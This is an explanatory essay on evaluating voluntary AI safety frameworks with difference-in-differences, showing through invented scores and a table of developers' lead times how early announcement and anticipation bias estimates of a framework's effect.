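# Anticipation effects in evaluations of voluntary AI safety frameworks

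## What is a voluntary AI safety framework, and how could one test whether it works?

A voluntary AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says, without being legally required to, how it will test for and limit severe risks from its models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research beyond what people can supervise. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. To test whether a framework changes what a developer does, one could use difference-in-differences, a standard social science method for questions about cause and effect. The method needs a period before the commitment to compare against, but AI developers often announce a commitment months before they carry it out, so it is not obvious when that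 period ends.

### What the frameworks contain

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and eleven other companies have followed: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of every developer's framework in September 2026 and found no additional developers. All twelve are among the twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 to publish such a framework.

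The core of a typical framework is an if-then rule. OpenAI's rule for biology is one example, set out alongside other developers' rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI sets a capability threshold called "High", which a model reaches if it could give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It then runs evaluations, which test what the model can do when testers try hard to draw the ability out. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a further threshold, "Critical", safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

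Not every developer includes every part. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and safeguards on deployment in all twelve. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

Some of those halting conditions have since changed. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that a developer that stops alone falls behind less careful ones. The company still makes a narrower promise to delay when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. Meta made a similar change in April 2026, when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy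 with mitigations" as the consequence of its high-risk threshold. Anthropic alone has published nine versions of its policy, by Zhu's count, so anyone testing "the framework" has to say which version, and preferably which clause.

The word "voluntary" fairly describes the frameworks developers published from 2023 to 2025, but it fits less well what the largest developers publish now. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum fine under this law at $1 million per violation, and notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The European Union's AI Act creates duties for developers of the most capable models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice that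 also calls for a framework. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that most risk management initiatives in the industry were still voluntary.

### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

Suppose a framework "works" if it makes a developer behave more safely than the developer otherwise would have. Comparing a safety practice before and after adoption can't isolate this effect, because the difference would also include the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, and a lot changes quickly in the AI industry.

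Seven of the twelve developers first published a framework between 3 and 17 February 2025, according to the dates in Zhu's collection. A before-and-after study of those seven would mostly compare 2024 with the period that followed. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) brings together developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, which show that prompt-injection attacks (inputs written to get a model past its safeguards) became slightly less successful. A company that adopted a framework in February 2025 would therefore probably look better on this measure afterwards, even if the framework had no effect.

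Law and politics also put pressure on all developers at once. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. In September 2026, six developers signed a further pledge at the White House on internal controls and independent audits, with no enforcement mechanism. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there that developers were "moving together as one", as reported by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Moving together may be good for safety, but it makes it harder to work out what a single commitment did.

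Zhu's own data contain a small example of the problem. Zhu measured how often developers revise a commitment without identifying the change in their published account of the revision. The share of unidentified changes was 60% before the California law took effect and 67% after. The law could have made disclosure worse, different companies could have happened to revise different documents in the two periods, or the difference could be noise, since there were only three revisions in one period and five in the other. Zhu draws no causal conclusion, which seems right.

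### Subtracting the industry's own trend

Difference-in-differences tries to repair the comparison by bringing in a comparison group: developers that did not adopt the commitment in the period studied. Whatever moves the whole industry should move them too, so their change over time is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. In words, the method takes the change among adopters and subtracts the change in the comparison group. In symbols, with $\bar{Y}$ for the average outcome, $A$ for adopters and $C$ for the comparison group,

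$$\text{DiD} = (\bar{Y}_{A,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{A,\text{before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{C,\text{before}}).$$

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the outcome is the share of major model releases for which a developer publishes dangerous-capability test results on the day of release. This share rises from 40% to 70% among developers that adopt the commitment, and from 30% to 45% in a comparison group that does not. A before-and-after comparison of the adopters gives an estimated effect of 30 percentage points. Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's 15-point increase, which reduces the estimate to 15 points.

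As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a difference-in-differences study of these frameworks. Existing work mostly scores developers. Stelling and colleagues score the text of the frameworks, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores sixteen companies on how far they have carried out an earlier set of pledges from 2023. Either kind of score can indicate where a company stands, but it cannot show what the commitment changed because it includes no measurement from before the commitment.

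A study would also need a comparison group, and there are few candidates. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but have not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, which also signed, have published documents of a different sort. The six are an awkward comparison group because they have also promised to publish a framework. If some of them are already preparing to, they don't show how an industry without commitments would behave.

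Even with good data, the subtraction gives the right answer only under certain conditions. It helps to say first what the right answer is.

The quantity of interest is the *effect on adopters*: the average effect of a commitment on the developers that adopted it. The literature calls it the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT. Write $Y(1)$ for a developer's outcome if it adopts the commitment and $Y(0)$ for the same developer's outcome if it does not. Then

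$$\text{ATT} = E[\,Y_{\text{after}}(1) - Y_{\text{after}}(0) \mid A\,],$$

where $E$ means an average and the bar means "among adopters". Only the first term is observable. Nobody gets to see Anthropic's 2024 without a Responsible Scaling Policy, so the second term has to come from an assumption. The effect on adopters is also a statement about adopters alone. Companies that volunteer for a commitment may be the ones that find it easiest to keep, and the same commitment might do more, or less, at a company that had to be pushed into it.

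*Parallel trends* is the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount had there been no commitment:

$$E[\,Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid A\,] = E[\,Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid C\,].$$

The two groups can start at different levels, as they do in the invented example, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the commitment. There are specific reasons to doubt this for AI developers. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. A company with a weaker model had no such reason to act, whether or not it had a framework. The California law also applies to large frontier developers, which are more likely than other developers to have adopted a framework. In both cases the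 adopters' safety practices would have improved faster than the comparison group's even without the commitment, and the subtraction would count that difference as an effect of the commitment.

The *no-anticipation assumption* says that nobody changes behaviour before implementation because they know it is coming. In symbols,

$$E[\,Y_{\text{before}}(1) \mid A\,] = E[\,Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid A\,],$$

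which is to say that the adopters' "before" figure is the same as it would have been in a world where the commitment never existed. This is easy to overlook, since it sounds like common sense that a cause cannot act before it happens. But an effect can certainly arrive before a *rule* does, if people know about the rule. Homeowners who hear that a subsidy for solar panels starts in June may well put off buying in May. When both assumptions hold, the adopters' baseline is clean, the comparison group's change stands in for the one nobody can observe, and the formula gives the effect on adopters.

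### Decision, announcement, implementation

A commitment has at least three dates, but so far "before" and "after" have referred to it as if it happened on a single day.

The earliest date is that of the internal decision, when the people in charge settle on a new practice. Outsiders seldom learn this date, but they can sometimes infer that it came well before the public one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others agreed to the ten voluntary Dumfries House Principles in late 2026, after negotiations that had started two months earlier, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A company in such talks has a fair idea of what it is about to promise and can start preparing before the public announcement.

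The next date is the announcement date, when the commitment becomes public. It is the easiest to find because it appears on a published document, so evaluators may mistake it for the date of the commitment itself.

The implementation date is the day the promised practice takes effect inside the company, and the lead time is the time between announcement and implementation. A company may publish a framework before implementing it. The *Second Key Update* describes frameworks as setting out tests and measures that developers "intend to implement" as their models become more capable. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised in its framework to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models, so by its own account it had not yet implemented the practice when it published the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI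 Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records publication and implementation separately. It lists Anthropic and xAI as having published a framework and substantially implemented it, based on their own survey answers. It lists OpenAI's implementation as in progress and the extent of Google DeepMind's and Meta's as unclear.

Secrecy only partly explains that last category, because an if-then rule may have no fixed implementation date. A safeguard that applies once a model crosses a threshold takes effect whenever such a model appears, which could be next month or never. Different clauses of one framework can therefore start at different times, and loose wording can make it hard to tell whether a clause has started. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most significant actions, such as pausing development.

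A researcher who wants to run the subtraction has to pick one date to divide "before" from "after". Choosing the implementation date, when the practice takes hold, puts the whole lead time between announcement and implementation in the "before" period. The company may have already changed its behavior during that time. Its staff may have been building the promised tests and trying them on current models, or rushing out a release while the old rules still applied. If so, the adopters' 40% in the invented example would already include some of the commitment's effect, good or bad, and the 15 points would be measured from the wrong baseline.

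## How does an early announcement bias the estimate, and in which direction?

An early announcement shifts the standard estimate by the size of the anticipation effect, in the opposite direction. The framework looks weaker than it is if adopters begin to comply during the lead time, and stronger than it is if they delay safety work or rush to release a model before the new rules apply.

Suppose an evaluator scores each developer's safety practice from 0 to 100 before the announcement, during the lead time, and after implementation. The numbers in this example are invented.

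| Invented scores | Before announcement | Lead time | After implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 40 | 52 | 60 |
| Comparison group | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| Gap between them | 5 | 15 | 21 |

The comparison group gains 2 points per period. If the parallel trends assumption holds, adopters would have gained the same without the commitment and scored 40, 42 and 44. They scored 52 during the lead time, so the anticipation effect is 10 points, and 60 after implementation, so the full effect of the commitment is 16 points. A researcher who compares only the last two columns, the periods just before and just after implementation, finds that adopters gain 8 points and the comparison group gains 2, which gives an estimate of 6 instead of 16.

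### Where the missing ten points go

The general result takes three lines of algebra. It starts from the usual subtraction, written with $Y(1)$ for outcomes with the commitment and $Y(0)$ for outcomes without it. "Before" now means the lead time:

$$\text{DiD} = E[\,Y_{\text{after}}(1) - Y_{\text{before}}(1) \mid A\,] - E[\,Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid C\,].$$

Parallel trends lets us swap the comparison group's change for the change that adopters would have had without the commitment:

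$$\text{DiD} = E[\,Y_{\text{after}}(1) - Y_{\text{before}}(1) \mid A\,] - E[\,Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid A\,].$$

All four terms now concern adopters, so we can regroup them by period:

$$\text{DiD} = \underbrace{E[\,Y_{\text{after}}(1) - Y_{\text{after}}(0) \mid A\,]}_{\text{effect on adopters (ATT)}} - \underbrace{E[\,Y_{\text{before}}(1) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid A\,]}_{\text{anticipation effect, } \psi}.$$

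In the example, 6 = 16 − 10. The estimate is correct if $\psi$ is zero, as the no-anticipation assumption requires. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the method, calls this an "important and often hidden assumption".

Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, prove a version of this result in which the first term is the effect of *implementing* a policy. Their proof also assumes that whoever plans the policy always carries it out, and that the plan affects later outcomes only through implementation. The algebra above doesn't need the second assumption because it treats the whole commitment, including the announcement, as the cause. The difference between the two versions matters a lot for voluntary pledges.

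The anticipation effect is an average, so very different behaviour can produce the same figure. In *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior*, Gong (2022) writes the bias as the share of treated units that anticipate multiplied by the average effect among those units. An effect of 10 points could mean that every adopter improved by 10 points more than it otherwise would have, or that half improved by 20 points more and the rest did not anticipate at all. Because there are so few AI developers, one company could account for most of the effect.

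Using the average of all earlier periods as the baseline reduces the bias but does not remove it. The adopters' baseline is then 46 and the comparison group's is 36, so the estimate is (60 − 46) − (39 − 36) = 11. This is closer to 16 because the average includes a clean period as well as the lead time. The remaining bias depends on the share of the "before" data that falls in the lead time. Here that share is half, so 5 of the 10 points of bias remain. If it were one period in ten, 1 point would remain.

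### Early compliance, delay and the rush to release

When developers take a framework seriously enough to comply early, the framework can look useless in an evaluation. Suppose adopters finish all the promised work during the lead time, scoring 58 just before implementation and 60 afterward. If the comparison group also gains 2 points over that period, the estimated effect is zero, even though the full effect is 16.

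Adopters could even overshoot. If they score 62 during the lead time, perhaps because they make a show of effort around the announcement, and then settle at 60, the estimate is −4. Anticipation in the same direction as the effect therefore pulls the estimate "toward zero", as it is commonly summarized, only if the anticipation effect is not too large. Gong assumes that it is no larger than the effect of the policy itself, arguing that people respond less to a policy they only expect than to one they can see. This is reasonable for teachers guessing at a retirement scheme, as in Gong's application, but less obviously so for a company that writes its own policy and knows what is coming.

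Suppose instead that adopters' score falls to 34 during the lead time, because they postpone safety work until the new procedures exist or release a model quickly while the old rules still apply. Without the commitment they would have scored 42, so the anticipation effect is −8. They then reach 60 as before. The standard estimate is (60 − 34) − (39 − 37) = 24, which is 1.5 times the full effect of 16, because it includes adopters' recovery from a dip that the commitment caused.

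Anticipation of a law has had a similar effect. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, mention research by Lueck and Michael on landowners who killed endangered animals on their land before a law meant to preserve the species could stop them from developing the habitat. A study that started counting animals just before the law took effect would have had an artificially low baseline.

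The rule also holds for outcomes where lower is better, such as the number of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. If adopters reduce these attacks before implementation, less of the reduction happens afterward, so the framework looks less effective than it is.

A single framework could produce both kinds of response. A company might start building its new tests immediately and also bring forward the release of a model that would otherwise have to pass them. A score that averages testing and release decisions might then barely change during the lead time, even though the estimate for testing would be too low and the estimate for release decisions too high. Measuring each practice separately would at least keep these errors separate.

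Besides misestimating the effect after implementation, the standard analysis leaves out the effect before it. Malani and Reif call the earlier effect *ex ante* and the later one *ex post*, and both belong to a policy's full effect over time. With early compliance, the invented framework adds 10 points during the lead time and 16 in the next period, a total of 26, but the standard estimate is 6. With delay, it subtracts 8 points and then adds 16, a total of 8, but the standard estimate is 24. The standard analysis therefore gives the lower estimate in the case where the framework did more good over the two periods.

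### Why a pre-trend cannot settle the matter

So far the example has taken parallel trends for granted. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, drops that assumption too. Let $\delta_{\text{after}}$ be the number of points by which adopters would have outgained the comparison group between the lead time and the period after implementation, even with no commitment. Then

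$$\text{ATT} = \text{DiD} + \psi - \delta_{\text{after}}.$$

Early compliance makes the estimate too low, and a faster underlying trend among adopters makes it too high. Evaluations of AI developers could easily have both problems, since the companies most likely to adopt frameworks also had other reasons to tighten their protections.

The obvious move is to look at the data from before implementation. In the example, adopters outgained the comparison group by 10 points between the first period and the lead time, which is a large pre-trend. Unfortunately, the pre-trend is a mixture of the same two things. Fenaroli shows that it equals the violation of parallel trends in that period plus the *change* in the anticipation effect since the period before. If there was no anticipation before the announcement, then

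$$10 = \delta_{\text{before}} + \psi.$$

One equation cannot determine two unknowns. Each of the following readings fits the invented data perfectly:

| Reading of the 10-point pre-trend | Anticipation effect | Further divergence after implementation | Effect on adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All anticipation, as the example stipulates | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Half anticipation, half a trend that continues | 5 | 5 | 6 |
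| All a difference in trends, which then stops | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All a difference in trends, which continues | 0 | 10 | −4 |

The last row shows the estimate a researcher gets by extrapolating the pre-trend, a common response when the groups were already diverging. The gap between adopters and the comparison group grew from 5 to 15, so the extrapolated gap is 25, but the actual gap was only 21. The researcher concludes that the framework made adopters 4 points less safe, although by construction it made them 16 points safer. The standard estimate already subtracts the anticipation effect once, and the correction subtracts it again (16 − 10 − 10 = −4). With delay, the correction overstates the effect, giving 32.

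In the second row, the standard estimate of 6 is correct only because two errors happen to cancel. More generally, if the part of the pre-trend that is not anticipation continues at the same pace, the effect on adopters is $2\psi - 4$. This is positive if anticipation accounts for more than 2 of the 10 points and negative if it accounts for less. We can't determine how much of the 10 points is anticipation from the scores alone, so we can't determine even the sign of the effect from them.

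Fenaroli proves that without some limit on anticipation and on differences in trends, the data are compatible with any effect. *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) also notes that assuming parallel trends alone is not enough. Some researchers therefore assume a limit on the anticipation effect and report bounds instead of a single number.

Malani and Reif pointed out a decade earlier that anticipation can produce the same pre-trend as a policy adopted in response to the outcome, or to something that moves with the outcome. Researchers who see a pre-trend usually conclude that the policy was such a response. Malani and Reif argue that anticipation is a reasonable explanation when people look ahead, have information about the coming policy and gain something by acting early. A developer that drafts its own framework certainly has the information, but whether it gains by acting early is a question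 about companies that can't be settled by looking at the pre-trend. Malani and Reif offer no statistical test that sharply separates the two explanations. In their own study of limits on damages in American lawsuits, they rely on the history of the reforms and on newspaper coverage beforehand. Their estimates shrink a great deal when they allow each state its own trend.

Attributing an early divergence to anticipation can also make a result appear more robust. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) examines the effect of minimum wage increases on teenage employment, where the groups had already begun to diverge in the year before treatment. It calculates how strong an overlooked confounder would have to be to make the estimated effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. This threshold is 4.38% when the analysis rules out anticipation and 10.46% when it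 allows one year of it. Because counting the early divergence as part of the effect makes the same data look more than twice as robust, there is good reason to ask for evidence before accepting that interpretation.

Anticipation can also bias the estimate when the pre-trend is flat. In Fenaroli's model of a job-training programme, officials assign training to workers whose earnings have recently been low. Some of these workers have only had a bad spell, so even without training their earnings would recover, growing faster than other workers' earnings. But once they hear that training is coming, they search less hard for work, which lowers their earnings in the meantime. Fenaroli cites research by Crépon and colleagues, who found that people leave unemployment more slowly after learning of future training. The recovery and the reduced search have opposite effects on the pre-trend and could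 cancel out, leaving it flat. Both still bias the estimate upward, because the recovery continues after training begins and the reduced search has lowered the baseline. An AI developer would fit this pattern if it adopted a framework after an unusually careless release and then postponed safety work until the framework took effect.

A flat pre-trend can also come from data that start too late. If every "before" observation falls within the lead time and adopters hold a steady 10-point head start throughout, the pre-trend is flat because anticipation doesn't change, but the estimate is still 10 points too low. Adopters may also have begun preparing before the announcement, when executives made the internal decision. In that case, the 40 in the first column already includes some of the effect, and the true figure is higher than 16.

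The comparison group may anticipate as well. Malani and Reif describe two states where doctors equally expect a cap on damages, but only one state goes on to adopt it. The pre-trends are parallel even though there is anticipation in both. For AI, imagine that the comparison developers also expect to publish a framework and raise their lead-time score to 47 instead of 37. Both groups have now gained 12 points since the first period, so the pre-trend is zero. What happens next matters:

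- If the comparison developers drop their plans and return to 39, the standard estimate is (60 − 52) − (39 − 47) = 16. The anticipation effects cancel and the answer is correct.
- If they keep their new practices and score 49, the estimate is (60 − 52) − (49 − 47) = 6. Going back to the first period as the baseline gives 6 as well, because the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without commitments.

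If the comparison developers had prepared more than the adopters and then stopped, the estimate would have been above 16. Gong finds that the direction of the bias is ambiguous when both groups anticipate. The simple rule about early compliance and delay holds when the comparison group isn't preparing for anything, but six of the most natural candidates for that group have promised to publish their own frameworks.

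Waiting for more data does not remove the bias either. In Fenaroli's formula for later periods, differences in trends accumulate, while the error from anticipation stays the same size because the baseline does not change. Suppose that, one period later, adopters score 66 and the comparison group scores 41. The full effect has grown to 20, but the standard estimate is 10, which is still 10 points too low.

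### The same numbers on an event-study plot

An event study reports a separate estimate for each period, usually plotted as dots around the implementation date. In the conventional version, each dot is the gap between the two groups in that period minus the gap in the last period before implementation. Here, that last period is the lead time, when the gap is 15, so the dots are at −10, 0 and +6.

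A reader will probably be unimpressed by this plot, because the dots rise in nearly a straight line that flattens slightly after implementation. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, explains that people usually find an effect more convincing if the dots jump or bend near the treatment date, since a smooth difference in trends could not explain that. The invented framework does not meet this standard.

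With delay, the plotted points are +8, 0 and +24. They dip and then jump at implementation, which is the pattern readers hope to see. Judging estimates by that pattern therefore favours those that are too high over those that are too low.

The shape of the plot also depends on the software. Roth ran several popular packages on simulated data with no treatment effect, in which the treated group drifted upward relative to the comparison group. The conventional method produced a straight line. The R package for a method by Callaway and Sant'Anna, on its default settings, produced a bend at the treatment date. The Stata package for a method by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, which predicts what treated units would have done from all their untreated periods, produced a sudden drop. The two newer packages use one baseline for the dots before treatment and another for the dots after it.

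Applied to the invented scores, the defaults give three different pictures, and moving the baseline to before the announcement gives a fourth:

| Method | Before announcement | Lead time | After implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional event study | −10 | 0 | +6 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna, default | no dot | +10 | +6 |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, default | 0 | +10 | +11 |
| Baseline before the announcement | 0 | +10 | +16 |

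In the second row, the lead-time dot compares that period with the one before it, while the final dot compares implementation with the lead time. The 10 and the 6 are therefore successive gains that add up to 16, though they can look like a large early effect that then shrinks. In the third row, the final dot uses the average of both earlier periods as its baseline, so almost nothing seems to happen at implementation. A researcher can produce the fourth row by setting the software to allow for one period of anticipation. According to *Base periods*, the documentation for one such package, the program then measures effects from the last observed period before the anticipation window.

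The packages' arithmetic is correct, but anyone judging from a plot whether developers acted early has to know which period's value is subtracted to get each point. By Roth's account, period-by-period comparisons may make anticipation easier to spot, while a single fixed baseline makes long-running differences in trends easier to see. Callaway pointed out this advantage of period-by-period comparisons in a blog post, *Universal vs. Varying Base Period in Event Studies*.

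Real plots also have margins of error, and for AI developers these would be wide. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) observes that researchers often take early dots that are statistically indistinguishable from zero as support for both parallel trends and no anticipation. *Pretest with Caution*, an earlier paper by Roth, warns against relying on this, because such tests often have little power to detect a real pre-trend and because keeping only the studies that pass can make the remaining bias worse. With at most twelve adopters and about six companies to compare them with, the test might well miss a ten-point anticipation effect.

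### The effect of implementing and the effect of deciding

So far, the full 16 points have counted as the right answer. That depends on which question we choose to ask, and Piccininni and colleagues show that this choice determines whether anticipation causes any bias at all.

Piccininni and colleagues point out that the usual no-anticipation equation, taken literally, means only that next year's implementation does not affect this year's outcomes, which is trivially true. The *decision* to implement can change behaviour early, so they treat it as a separate cause that comes before the "before" measurement. Their example is the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A state applies to expand the programme some time before the expansion happens, and they cite evidence that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal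 government had approved the state's application.

This gives two effects. The *effect of deciding* compares adopters with a world in which they never decided on the commitment. In the example that is 60 against 44, or 16 points. The *effect of implementing* compares adopters with a world in which they decided on the commitment, announced it and prepared for it, but then did not implement it. We can't tell from the invented scores what they would have scored in that world. If none of the early progress would have lasted, they would have scored 44, and implementing also has an effect of 16 points. If all of it would have lasted, they would have moved from 52 to 54 along with the industry, and implementing has an effect of 6 points.

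Under that second possibility, anticipation does not bias the estimate. The standard estimate of 6 is the correct effect of implementing if adopters who had already prepared would, without implementing, have changed from then on by the same amount as the comparison group. This is the parallel trends assumption applied to implementation itself. It allows any amount of anticipation, because any earlier effect of the decision is part of the starting point.

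Piccininni and colleagues illustrate this with defective cars. Officials learn that some regions have received dangerous cars and decide to seize the cars, which takes two days. The news gets out at once, and the owners stop driving them. On the first day after the decision, these regions have an average of 10 accidents instead of the 15 they would otherwise have had. On the next day, with the cars seized, they have 8, but they would have had 8 without the seizure too, because nobody was driving the cars. Regions without defective cars also go from 10 accidents to 8, so difference-in-differences estimates an effect of zero.

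Seizing the cars did have zero effect on accidents. But if officials had never decided to seize them, there would have been 12 accidents on the second day, so the effect of the decision is −4. A newspaper that used the zero to report that "policy had no effect on accidents" would be wrong.

The effect of deciding is presumably the relevant one for judging whether AI developers should publish frameworks, since preparation during the lead time is one of the benefits. If the question is whether it matters that a company follows through once it has hired the staff and built the tests, the relevant effect is that of implementing. The estimates of 6 and 16 can both be right, as long as each is used only for the question it answers.

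Piccininni and colleagues give two conditions under which the two effects coincide, and their bias formula requires the same two. First, everyone who decides to implement the policy does so, and nobody implements it without deciding to. This may be reasonable when a parliament passes a law that takes effect on a fixed date. Second, the decision affects later outcomes only through implementation. This condition fails in their example of an unpopular policy that provokes strikes as soon as the government announces it, because the strikes damage the economy for years, whatever the policy itself does.

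Voluntary pledges can easily fail the first condition. Nobody can force a company to keep one, and companies sometimes revise them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. An if-then rule may also remain untriggered indefinitely if no model crosses its threshold. And a developer with no framework can run the same tests as a developer that has one.

Suppose the invented example has four adopters, all starting at 40. Three implement the practice and reach 60. The fourth abandons it and falls back to 44, the score it would have had anyway. The four now average 56, so the effect of deciding to adopt is 12, while the effect on the three that followed through is still 16. Moving the fourth company into the comparison group because it never implemented anything would wrongly raise the estimate. It scored 52 during the lead time, so its fall to 44 would look like a decline that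 the other three would have had without the practice.

The second condition is just as doubtful. A published framework gives journalists, customers and regulators a text to hold the company to, which could improve its behaviour even where it never implements the promised practice. Staff hired during the lead time may stay and do useful work after a plan changes. The announcement could also worsen the company's behaviour if it earns enough goodwill that outsiders stop pressing the company.

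Suppose outside scrutiny alone would leave adopters 4 points better off even if they cancelled the practice and lost their other gains. They would then score 48 without implementation. The effect of deciding is still 16 and the effect of implementing is 12. The standard estimate is still 6, which matches neither effect.

*Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) advises researchers to date a treatment from its announcement if they expect people to respond to the news. For a voluntary framework, the estimate then covers the effect of deciding to adopt it, including the effects of outside scrutiny and the cases where companies abandoned their promises. The baseline has to come from before the announcement, and ideally from before the company decided.

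## How far ahead do AI developers announce, and do they act before the date?

AI developers have promised lead times of zero to about ten months. The longest lead time in practice was about twenty months, for safeguards that depended on how capable a model turned out to be. Developers do some of the promised work before the announced date, but the public record rarely shows whether they did it because of the announcement.

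The table lists the main cases. The last column gives the time from the announcement to the promised start, or to the actual start if the company named no date.

| Commitment | Announced | Promised start | What happened | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | "Immediately" | Many companies already did part of it | None |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | 19 September 2023 | When a model needs them | Active from May 2025 | About 20 months |
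| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (beta) | December 2023 | No separate date | OpenAI reported using it on GPT-4o in May 2024 | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Early 2025 | Revised 4 February 2025, no exact start date | About 8 to 10 months |
| Seoul commitments: publish a framework | 21 May 2024 | 10 February 2025 | Seven companies first published on 3–17 February 2025 | 265 days |
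| xAI's updated framework | 10 February 2025 | 10 May 2025 | Published 20 August 2025 | 89 days promised, 191 actual |
| Microsoft's code of conduct for its models | September 2026 | 2027 | Not yet due | At least 3 months |

### From no lead time to most of a year

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a list of promises that included security testing before release and protection of unreleased model weights. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as commitments that the companies "have chosen to undertake immediately". For a reliable way of marking AI-generated content, this can only have meant starting work, since the companies were promising to develop one. For red-teaming, which means testing a system by simulating attacks on it, it meant continuing an existing practice.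 Many AI companies already did this, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The subject was also familiar, since the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had discussed responsible development with the President that May. Even with no lead time, a careful study would use a baseline from before that spring.

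In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. A second promise in the same text, to implement "current best practices" such as red-teaming for severe threats, had no lead time.

The Seoul commitments also had more than one announcement date. The UK government's official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added further signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Comparing the original sixteen signatories with the companies on METR's list identifies the additions as 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. A study that assumed all twenty companies had 265 days between announcement and deadline would be wrong about these four.

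Some companies that never signed the Seoul commitments also knew about them in advance. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, though only Zhipu signed there. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge with similar promises and sometimes identical wording. DeepSeek was therefore making its own promises during the same lead time, which makes it less suitable for a comparison group even though it has no framework on METR's list.

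Google DeepMind announced its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company aimed to have it "fully implemented by early 2025". Google DeepMind (2025) replaced it with version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted. Both dates were close to summits, so they may reveal little about how far the company's internal work had progressed. Version 2.0 does not give a date on which the first version took full effect.

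OpenAI published its framework as a beta in December 2023 and set no separate date for the full framework to take effect. When it released GPT-4o five months later, in May 2024, OpenAI reported having evaluated the model under the framework but did not release the scorecard of results it had promised in the framework.

The start-up xAI gave itself the shortest deadline. On 10 February 2025, the day the Seoul promise fell due, xAI (2025) published a draft that it expected to apply only to future models "not currently in development". It planned to update the draft within three months, by 10 May. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported at the time that the company had missed that date. xAI (2025) dated the finished version 20 August, 102 days late. A researcher who used 10 May as the implementation date would have counted more than three months with only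 a draft as part of the "after" period.

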